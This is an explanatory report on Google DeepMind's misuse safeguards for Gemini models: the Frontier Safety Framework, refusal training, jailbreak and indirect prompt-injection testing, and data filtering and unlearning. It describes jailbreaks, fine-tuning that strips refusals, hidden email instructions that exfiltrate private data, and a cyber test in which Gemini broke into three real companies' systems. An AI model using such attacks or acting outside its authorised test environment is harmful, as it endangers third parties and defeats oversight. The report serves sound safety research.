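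Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of these documents, shows that the card for Argon came only six weeks after the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap makes progress look faster than it was, because the Flash models are Google's lighter line. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from eight months earlier, is a fairer comparison.

The safety buffer worked as intended for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in March 2025, which gave Google about 19 months to prepare. The record on CBRN weapons is less reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in February 2026, but by October Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL itself. A Flash model may have set off an alert in between. Either way, Google began to strengthen its defenses before Argon. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes Google as saying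 that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, came with enhanced safeguards against both CBRN and cyber misuse.

### What the finding sets in motion

As with Deep Think, a model that Google cannot clear gets the treatment of one that has reached the CCL.

Under version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, the process then goes as follows:

1. Google builds safeguards against the particular capability. The options include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, identity checks and rewards for people who report flaws.
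2. It tests the safeguards and estimates the residual risk. If the result is poor, it improves the safeguards and tests again.
3. It adds a safety case.
4. An internal governance body reviews both documents and decides whether Google may release the model.
5. After release, Google watches for incidents. If it has to change the safety case materially, the case goes back to the governance body.

Argon's safety case has to be mitigation-based, which requires at least three claims to hold: the safeguards cover the requests that matter, attackers cannot get around them with the effort they are likely to make, and any remaining harm is tolerable. Google tested the first two claims directly. The third is a judgment, and the framework contains rules for making it.

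For a model at a misuse CCL, Google must meet two conditions. The safeguards on the model in use must bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level, and the protection of the model's weights must reach the recommended standard. The first condition applies only to release outside the company, so Google may continue to develop the model and use it internally before the safeguards are ready. Google considers its ordinary controls on staff, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to deal with misuse by insiders. Google may also protect the weights to a lower standard than recommended if it judges that standard adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better.

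Google may also release a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment, if the governance body accepts the risk.

The framework contains no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that safeguards should be proportionate, balancing safety with innovation. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model.

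### The factors reviewers may weigh

The framework lists five considerations for assessing residual risk. The first, the effectiveness of the safeguards, is the only one a laboratory can measure with any precision. If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and jailbreaks rarely work, reviewers may conclude that attackers are unlikely to succeed.

Reviewers may also consider how likely misuse is, how severe it would be, and whether either could get worse after the assessment. Someone may later write a better control program for the model or find a way to switch off a safeguard, so a correct assessment could be wrong within months.

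The scope of the release matters too, because a small private release exposes the model to fewer attackers. This may have helped justify releasing Argon early to defenders, but it cannot have helped justify Google's release of the model to the public.

The risk of a release also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. If a rival's public model is at the same CCL and has weaker safeguards, an attacker gains little from Google's model. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each can point to the least careful of the others, and standards may settle at that company's level.

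Finally, reviewers may look at how often people have misused models at this level and how serious the results were. The higher the rate, the stronger the safeguards would need to be. But a record without incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, and even one catastrophe would be too many. A new capability has little history, and older incidents date from when models could give attackers less help. Rare attacks can also be absent from the record by chance. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of one a year, there is still a 5 percent chance of seeing none in three years.

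### How Google tested whether the safeguards were enough

In its report on Argon, Google divides the tests of its misuse safeguards into coverage evaluations and adversarial robustness tests. The report has 34 pages on whether the model can do harm and eight on how well the safeguards work, though the release depended on the safeguards.

Coverage evaluations check whether the safeguards stop the full range of requests they should. A gap in coverage is the simplest kind of failure because the attacker doesn't need a trick. If a filter's training left out a certain class of toxin, a user can ask about it in plain words. Coverage is especially hard to define for cyberattacks, since a defender checking a network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same question.

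Robustness tests cover attackers who do use tricks. Google tested jailbreaks separately for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm, and it has a method for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Severity matters because one jailbreak may produce a paragraph that is already in textbooks, while another may unlock detailed help with any question the attacker asks. Developers do not yet share a scale for rating severity. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic has been creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure what a jailbreak lets someone do, and not just whether one is possible.

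Outside testers also tried to jailbreak Argon on biology and unlocked fewer than 1 percent of the sub-tasks, which is good evidence for the safeguards. The testers seem not to have found a jailbreak that works on every request, since one would have unlocked far more. An attacker would also need help with several steps in a row, so isolated answers may be of little use.

The percentage still depends on what the testers counted and how hard they tried. Suppose they unlocked eight of 1,000 sub-tasks. The published rate would be 0.8 percent whether the eight came from unrelated projects, which might be harmless, or made up the difficult part of a single route to a weapon, which would be serious.

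The red-team test that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2025 is better at catching this problem, because red-teamers try to find a counterexample to the developer's argument. Suppose the argument assumes that no jailbreak will take a novice through more than one difficult step of making a pathogen. In the example with eight sub-tasks, a single connected route would disprove that assumption, however low the average was.

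Shah and colleagues also wanted testers to have advantages over real attackers, who can make far more attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a filter, a team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a way through, while attackers who make 100,000 are almost certain to find one. If the testers instead attack a version of the filter with looser settings, which one attempt in 500 gets past, their chance rises to about 86 percent. The developer can then see what a successful attack looks like before outsiders find it, but still has to check whether the attack works at the normal settings.

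The result of under 1 percent is considerably more persuasive if the outside testers had advantages of this kind than if they had to work like ordinary users with a deadline.

### The arithmetic of layers

Google trains Argon to refuse harmful requests, applies further safeguards while the model is answering, and monitors accounts after launch. Layers like these add less protection when they fail on the same attacks.

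Suppose each of three layers misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of attacks get through all three. If the same attacks get past every layer, 10 percent get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. The real share is probably between these two figures. For example, if half the attacks that get past the first layer also get past the second, and half of those get past the third, then 2.5 percent get through.

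| How the failures are related | Attacks that get through, out of 10,000 | Attempts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 700 |
| Partly shared | 250 | About 27 |
| Fully shared | 1,000 | About 7 |

The last column assumes that an attacker keeps trying and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Even a 0.1 percent chance per attempt is not very low for someone who can automate the attempts, which is one reason to act against accounts. If Google suspends a user after 20 suspicious attempts, that user's chance of at least one success is about 2 percent when the failures are independent, 40 percent when they are partly shared and 88 percent when they are fully shared. A user who opens a new account gets another 20 attempts.

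The model and a filter that reads the same text are likely to share some failures. For example, a request disguised as a harmless school exercise may fool both. Monitoring an account over many conversations is more likely to fail for other reasons, because it can reveal a pattern that no single message contains. A developer that wants independent layers should therefore give them different information rather than just train three classifiers on similar examples.

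Averages can also mislead because attackers do not choose their methods at random. When someone finds a jailbreak that works, others copy it, so the small share of attacks that once got through can quickly become a large share of those in use. Separate scores for each layer do not measure how many attacks would get past more than one, so to estimate this overlap, testers have to take the attacks that beat one layer and run them against the others.

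### Who checks the judgment

Google designed the thresholds, set most of the tests, built the safeguards and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. No outside group appears to have published a replication of Argon's results. Replication would be difficult because Google has good reasons to keep its biological questions and attack simulations private, and outsiders normally can't use the model without its safeguards.

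In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, considers the April 2026 version an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. Google says in the framework that it has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns, but it doesn't say who makes which decision, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also doesn't explain in practical terms how severe harm from CBRN weapons differs from the merely significant harm covered by the TCL, although that difference determines whether Google must make a safety case for Argon.

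Google's report on Argon has sections on independent testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outside testers can find a jailbreak that the company missed or confirm that an attack works, but they don't decide how much risk the public should bear. The GovAI author also points out that Google promises outside involvement only "as needed", without saying when experts will take part or what information they will receive. Anthropic has gone further by committing to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

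Government review could add what a private tester lacks, such as secret intelligence about attackers and a view across several companies, but the framework does not guarantee such a review. Google says that it may involve governments where appropriate, and that it aims to inform them if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". An outside opinion would be most useful in judging whether a risk is unmitigated. But if Google decides that its safeguards are sufficient, its aim of informing the authorities no longer applies.

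Google has at least dealt with one complaint from 2025, when the public waited weeks after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro for any results of the dangerous capability tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to safety on the day of Argon's general release. The model card has the same date, and the safety report is more than 90 pages long. Outsiders now have much more to examine, though they still cannot repeat the tests.

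### The test that reached real companies

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cyber test. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several laboratories. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but a real company had the same name. In one run, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it found login details in a public repository and used them to enter other systems.

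According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that human error had caused the fictional name to overlap with a real internet domain, and that some test environments had internet access by accident. Either error alone would probably not have caused the incident. The same problems at Irregular had led to similar incidents with other laboratories' models.

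Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that it caused no damage, and that this was not misalignment. Gemini had mistaken the targets for part of the authorized test. The incident comes closest to what the 2025 paper calls a mistake, a category that Shah and colleagues left to ordinary safety engineering, which failed in this case.

The methods were basic, so the incident is little evidence of whether Gemini could carry out a sophisticated attack. Neither Sabin nor Xinhua names the version of the model, and there is no reason to assume it was Argon. The incident does show a drawback of realistic testing. Evaluators want a capable model, good tools and an environment that resembles the real world, and each of these makes an escape more harmful if the barriers fail. An escape also undermines the measurement, because a model that retrieves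 a password from the open internet may get credit for solving the challenge even though it went outside the test environment.

Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July, roughly two months after the incidents. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and that its testing partner has changed its procedures. Sabin cites a source who said Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on those procedures, including how to run tests with internet access.

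## Refusal training in Gemini and how it held up in tests

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google lists model training ahead of its other safeguards. A learned refusal is part of the model, so it needs no separate system. But outsiders have repeatedly got past refusals in both Gemini and competing models.

### How a model learns to refuse

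After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, including a request for instructions on making a bomb. Shah and colleagues write that the simplest way to get it to refuse is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation. Training on examples works better. The developer mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

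Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests and the responses it wants, such as a short refusal to explain how to make a bomb. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) in those responses more likely.

Preference pairs come next. Each contains a request, two responses and a label showing which response is better. The better response is the refusal if the request is for bomb-making instructions, and the helpful answer if someone asks how to remove a wine stain.

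Developers commonly use these pairs in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, they first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The main model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. It minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the model's preferences move toward the labels:

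L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ) ]

- x is the request, w the preferred response and l the rejected one.
- π(w|x) is the probability that the model gives response w to request x, and π(l|x) is the same for response l.
- π₀ gives the same probabilities for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A higher β keeps it closer.
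- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs, and L is the loss.

At the start of training, the model is identical to its copy, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With β set to 0.1, the loss for a pair falls to about 0.63 if training makes the refusal twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely. It falls to about 0.34 if the refusal becomes 100 times as likely and the harmful answer one hundredth as likely.

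The loss depends only on how likely the model is to give each response, so a model can reach a very low loss and still retain the information needed to make a bomb.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A developer has to teach its model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because nobody would use a model that prevented harm by refusing every request. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful.

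Suppose someone asks how to keep a protein sample stable in storage. A biology student needs to know this, and the answer is in ordinary laboratory manuals. Some toxins are proteins, so the same general advice might be of some use to a poisoner. The model should still answer, because nearly everyone who asks is harmless and the advice would help a poisoner very little.

In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked several chatbots 73 harmless science questions in beginner's language. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly blocked three of them, on protein storage and general bacterial growth. ChatGPT 5.2 left numbers out of its text on more than half of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most quantitative detail of the three on 78 percent of them, and Richter preferred it for scientific work. Richter measured detail by counting figures such as times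 and temperatures, which does not show whether an answer is correct.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals affects many people. Suppose that ten of a million biology questions come from people who intend harm. A model that wrongly refuses 1 percent of the honest questions turns away about 10,000 people to stop ten at most. This may be worth it if the ten could cause a catastrophe, but not if they could find the answer in a library.

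### Evidence that the training is shallow

Shah and colleagues question how deeply refusal training changes a model. They cite an argument that fine-tuning puts only a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has, and a finding that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few tokens of a response. If so, the model has learned to begin with a refusal much more thoroughly than to avoid harmful content, and an input that changes the opening could change the whole answer.

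These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show that every later form of refusal training is equally shallow. But they fit with how easily anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. Shah and colleagues also cite a finding that even harmless-looking training data can weaken a model's refusals.

The same problem affects some models whose weights are secret, because developers may let customers fine-tune them through an online interface, with checks on the training data. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that such models from several major developers reached near-maximum harmfulness scores after fine-tuning, despite those checks. It concludes that refusal safeguards in models open to fine-tuning are "illusory". That is a reasonable description when refusals are the only safeguard, but the result doesn't apply to chatbots that users can't fine-tune.

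A developer that offers fine-tuning can reject suspicious datasets, though Shah and colleagues expect training data to be harder to screen than ordinary prompts because there are more ways to attack. The developer can also mix its own refusal examples into the customer's data. Another method restricts fine-tuning to changes in directions that appear not to affect the model's safety training, and Shah and colleagues call its early results promising. The developer can also withhold fine-tuning for its most capable models.

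Fine-tuning can easily restore harmful answers because refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning is meant to make this harder by removing that knowledge.

### Training on failures

The basic defense against jailbreaks is adversarial training. Testers or automated programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to respond correctly to those inputs. The search then starts again on the improved model.

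One variation teaches the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's. Another, latent adversarial training, uses the same loop but searches for harmful changes to the model's internal signals instead of to its input text. A third, representation rerouting, identifies a pattern in those signals that accompanies jailbreaks and trains the model to move away from it.

Shah and colleagues still think it may be impossible to make a model fully resistant. Each round of training covers the attacks the search found and perhaps some similar ones, but nobody can list all possible attacks.

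Checking whether a defense has worked is also harder for text than for images. An image consists of numbers, so an attacker can use calculus to find the small changes that will do the most damage. Words can't be changed gradually in this way, which makes finding the worst possible input much harder. If a search finds no successful jailbreak, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. Evaluators face the same ambiguity when a model fails a dangerous capability test.

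### How Google hardened Gemini 2.5

Google's most detailed published results on adversarial training for Gemini concern attacks on users rather than misuse by them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that an attacker hides in data the model reads. For example, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email, and the email contains hidden instructions to send the user's private information to the attacker.

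The researchers used three automated attacks, which repeatedly improved a piece of malicious text and then tried it on new examples. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini used its email or calendar tool to send the private information. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defenses, at least one attack succeeded on more than 70 percent of the test examples in every setting. Developing a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

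To harden Gemini 2.5, the team created many realistic conversations in which the model used tools. The team then generated attacks that worked, inserted them into the conversations, and wrote correct responses in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. The team trained Gemini on these examples with supervised fine-tuning and also used reinforcement learning.

The team then adapted its attacks to the new model and ran them again. The table shows how often the attacks got Gemini to leak a passport number with no outside filters in place.

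| Tool and type of attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, natural language, first method | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, natural language, second method | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, natural language, first method | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, natural language, second method | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random text | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points. It also fell for the calendar tool, which was not in the training data, so the training carried over to a new tool. But the average is misleading, because one attack on the calendar still worked almost every time, and attackers would choose that one.

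Gemini 2.5 did much better against attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. On a set of 1,799 prompts, these attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

As a second defense, the researchers added a warning after the untrusted data that told the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, the strongest attack on the calendar task succeeded 10.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent of the time against the hardened Gemini 2.5. Most of the drop from 94.6 to 6.2 percent therefore seems to come from the warning. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning is too closely suited to their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra action. It could also get in the way when a user does want to share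 private information.

The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general abilities. The hardened model matched other top models on a public leaderboard at its launch. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) acknowledges that no model is completely immune and says the company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### What carries over to malicious users

The success rates don't measure how well Gemini resists a malicious user. To resist a hidden instruction, the model has to recognize that it came from someone other than the user. When the user is the attacker, the model instead has to judge whether the request itself is harmful. Shi and colleagues point out that a model with perfect judgment about harmful content could still follow a hidden instruction to forward an email, since forwarding emails is normally harmless.

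An attacker who hides an instruction needs the model to take one exact action with the right data, whereas a jailbreaker can often accept any of many harmful answers. This gives an automated search for jailbreaks more ways to succeed. But someone who wants to cause severe harm needs a correct and complete answer, which a jailbreak may not produce.

For both threats, testers should adapt their attacks to each new defense, because old attacks make a model look safer than it is. Developers should also not expect a model to resist attacks better just because it is more capable. Google had tested successive Gemini models since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues found that those better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

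### Outside tests of Gemini's refusals

Gemini has done well in some outside tests. *Automating Deception* (2025) used conversations that gradually build up to a forbidden request. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.2 percent of the attempts to get illegal content succeeded, and none of the attempts to get offensive content did. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports a much higher attack success rate of 24.75 percent for the Gemini 2.5 generation, but a sharply lower rate for Gemini 3. The large gap between the two results for Gemini 2.5 shows how much a score depends on the attacks and requests that testers choose.

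In August 2026, *aiXamine* (2026) compared direct jailbreaks with an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the model's answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | Direct attacks, first set | Direct attacks, second set | Adaptive attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 96.00 | 98.46 |
| GPT-5 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75.00 | 90.21 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.90 | 96.15 | 20.00 | 70.35 |
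| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.00 | 99.46 |

Gemini's overall score is the average of the other three. The 20 matters more than that average, for the same reason that Google's average for Gemini 2.5 was misleading. Claude-4.5 scored 96 on the same attack, so the limits of current technology don't explain Gemini's weakness. Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model with the highest score in the table, may refuse very well as long as nobody retrains it, which its open weights make possible.

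Google's open model Gemma 4 31B also did well on the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), giving fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Across all the systems tested, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. Gemma's result is good evidence that the benchmark's attacks didn't work on it, but doesn't measure how many plain harmful requests it answered.

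Small tests can't show which model's refusals hold up best. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an AI attacker got past Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in one of five conversations and Claude Opus 4.6's in two of five. With only five conversations, the attacker's true success rate against Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 70 percent. The attacking model also refused to write three of its ten possible attacks on Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than planned.

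### Missed warning signs in questions about biology

In the second part of Richter's study of biological misuse, 11 questions contained a detail that hinted at a harmful purpose, with no jailbreak or other attempt to disguise the request. Gemini, which had been the most useful model on harmless questions, was the worst at noticing these hints. According to Richter's notes, it failed on eight of the 11 questions, more than any of the other three models.

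Richter then held four longer conversations with Gemini about hazardous substances, of eight to 19 prompts each, through different Google products. According to Richter, Gemini gave details in all four that it should have withheld, and two were high-severity cases. In one of these, the user never stated a harmful purpose, and each message might have been acceptable on its own, but the requests moved from a hazardous substance to places where crowds would gather, and that sequence was a warning sign.

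This is weak evidence about how often Gemini fails. One person chose the prompts and judged the answers, and ran the long conversations only on Gemini. To avoid publishing dangerous details, Richter had Gemini read the conversations and confirm the descriptions, which is not an independent check. The study doesn't include laboratory work or a comparison with what a beginner could find online, and Richter acknowledges that some of the information is easy to find.

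Google had judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its alert threshold for CBRN weapons, after experts found that it added little to what was on the web. Richter's findings suggest a gap in coverage, but they don't contradict that judgment, because a model can answer a question it should refuse without bringing anyone much closer to a weapon. The same gap would matter more in a more capable model, such as Argon.

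### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organization that tests frontier models, often in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of this work. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

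In some cases, jailbreaking had become much harder. AISI tested two models released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

AISI doesn't name the models, so these figures don't show how well Gemini did. The improvement was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), which agrees with Google's experience with hidden instructions. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

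Seven hours of manual work is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but not for an organized group, and others can copy the jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness. The work may not stay manual, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By October, however, outside testers had unlocked fewer than 1 percent of biology sub-tasks on Gemini 4 Argon, so at least some later defenses held up better.

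### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though they make AI systems safer in another way. By alignment they mean, roughly, getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want.

They argue that a person can't carry out a complicated plan with a system that won't reliably follow instructions. Training from human feedback makes a model more helpful, honest and predictable, and so more useful to criminals too. They accept that the same feedback works against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks get around refusals, and a small amount of fine-tuning can overwrite them. They add that a model without training in helpfulness would be much less dangerous, even if it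 had never been taught to refuse.

Direct preference optimization trains a model to favor whichever response is labeled as preferred, whether or not that response is safe. A malicious developer, or someone who stole the weights, could therefore use similar methods to make a model serve harmful goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff follows from the meaning of alignment. In principle, developers could align a system with the interests of everyone, including potential victims. A highly capable system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might even be very hard to misuse. However, customers want assistants that do as they ask, and safety researchers want systems that people can correct, so developers are under pressure not to build such a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are writing about future systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and they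 call the matter "necessarily speculative".

The strength of the argument depends on which models are compared. A helpful assistant that sometimes refuses is probably more useful to an attacker than a raw pretrained model, but no company would sell the raw model as an assistant. The realistic alternative is a helpful model that doesn't refuse, and refusal training lowers the risk compared with that. The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat alignment in general as protection against misuse, but it does little to justify giving up refusal training.

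Test results only partly support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument. Google observed that better instruction-following sometimes made models easier to attack, which fits the argument well. But hardening Gemini 2.5 reduced successful attacks without a noticeable loss of ability, so a developer can sometimes improve security without making the model less useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow for this, since they see no similarly direct path to misuse from robustness research, which includes training against adversarial inputs.

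### Refusal as one layer

Because refusals can fail, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, like Shah and colleagues, favor several independent protections. They also favor measures such as outside risk assessments and identity checks for customers, and think such measures can reduce misuse without making an AI system more likely to escape human control.

There is some evidence that layering safeguards helps. AISI says the progress it saw on biological misuse came after several companies added safeguards, including real-time monitoring, faster repair of universal jailbreaks, and new forms of safety training. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) argues that developers have a moral duty to add safeguards specific to biology rather than rely only on general alignment training.

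The other layers can compensate less when the user isn't logged in, as in one of Richter's four conversations, which took place in Google Search's AI Mode. Google could still run a filter on such a conversation, but it would have no account to suspend and no account history to check for patterns. If the filter also missed a request that the model failed to refuse, the user would get an answer.

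## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model: filtering and unlearning experiments

Capability suppression is meant to leave a model without dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals finds little of use. Researchers have had some success with this in small models, mostly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. But anyone who has the weights can usually teach the model that knowledge again for very little money.

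### The standard for removal

Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a capability is truly removed if restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

A model can fail every question on a subject and still fall short of this standard. Suppose a model with no knowledge of virology needs 100 million tokens of text to learn it. A second model had that knowledge, went through unlearning, and now fails every virology question. If it relearns the subject from one million tokens, most of the knowledge was still in its weights.

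Researchers check for this with a relearning test. They fine-tune the suppressed model on text about the forbidden subject and measure how much training it takes to match a model that learned the subject normally. They can also fix the amount of training and measure how much knowledge comes back. Testers should try several training settings and report the most successful, because an attacker would also look for the settings that work best.

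Partial suppression can still reduce risk, particularly when the weights are private. Relearning requires changing the weights, which someone who can only send prompts to Gemini cannot do. Publishing the weights lets others change them, so a method that works well enough for a closed model may do little once the weights are public.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to remove text about the dangerous subject from the training data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text.

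Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", which the researchers had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether the content was a concern. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed the word search and needed no further check, so filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught, about 8 percent of the documents.

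The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on this test, while random guessing would score 25. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and lost no measurable general ability.

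O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal signals on harmful topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, but its effect quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with web search could look up much of what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could run the same search, which limits how much the model adds. But a model that can read and combine fifty papers may still save that person a lot of work. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but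 no defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Filtering whole documents is also imprecise, because it discards a long, useful article over a few dangerous paragraphs and misses a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They either left the unwanted tokens in the training text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. As a harmless substitute for removing weapons knowledge, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

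Token filtering worked much better than document filtering. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on questions from other fields.

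Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

### What relearning costs

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning the removed subject for up to 10,000 training steps, or 305 million tokens of text about it. That was more than ten times as long as for models with safeguards added after training.

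It is still a small amount compared with the original training, which used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes close to 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip and costs about $50. At the same price per token, training the model from scratch would cost about $90,000.

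This comparison makes filtering look worse than it is, because training from scratch also teaches the model grammar, arithmetic and everything else. Shah and colleagues' proposed standard instead compares relearning a subject with teaching it to a model that never learned it. A perfectly filtered model has never learned the subject, so it meets the standard by definition. But if the subject is cheap to teach, an attacker might need to spend only about $50 to teach it to a model that fully meets the standard.

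The attacker also needs the right text, which may cost far more than the computing power. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to compile. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. The effect was large for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and close to zero for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's lost performance for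 at most about $80.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning take more training by adding active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Relearning took three times as many tokens at 113 million parameters and 20 times as many at about 1 billion.

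| Model and method | Tokens in original training | Tokens to relearn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, filtering | 550 billion | Up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, filtering | 315 billion | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25 to 0.42% |
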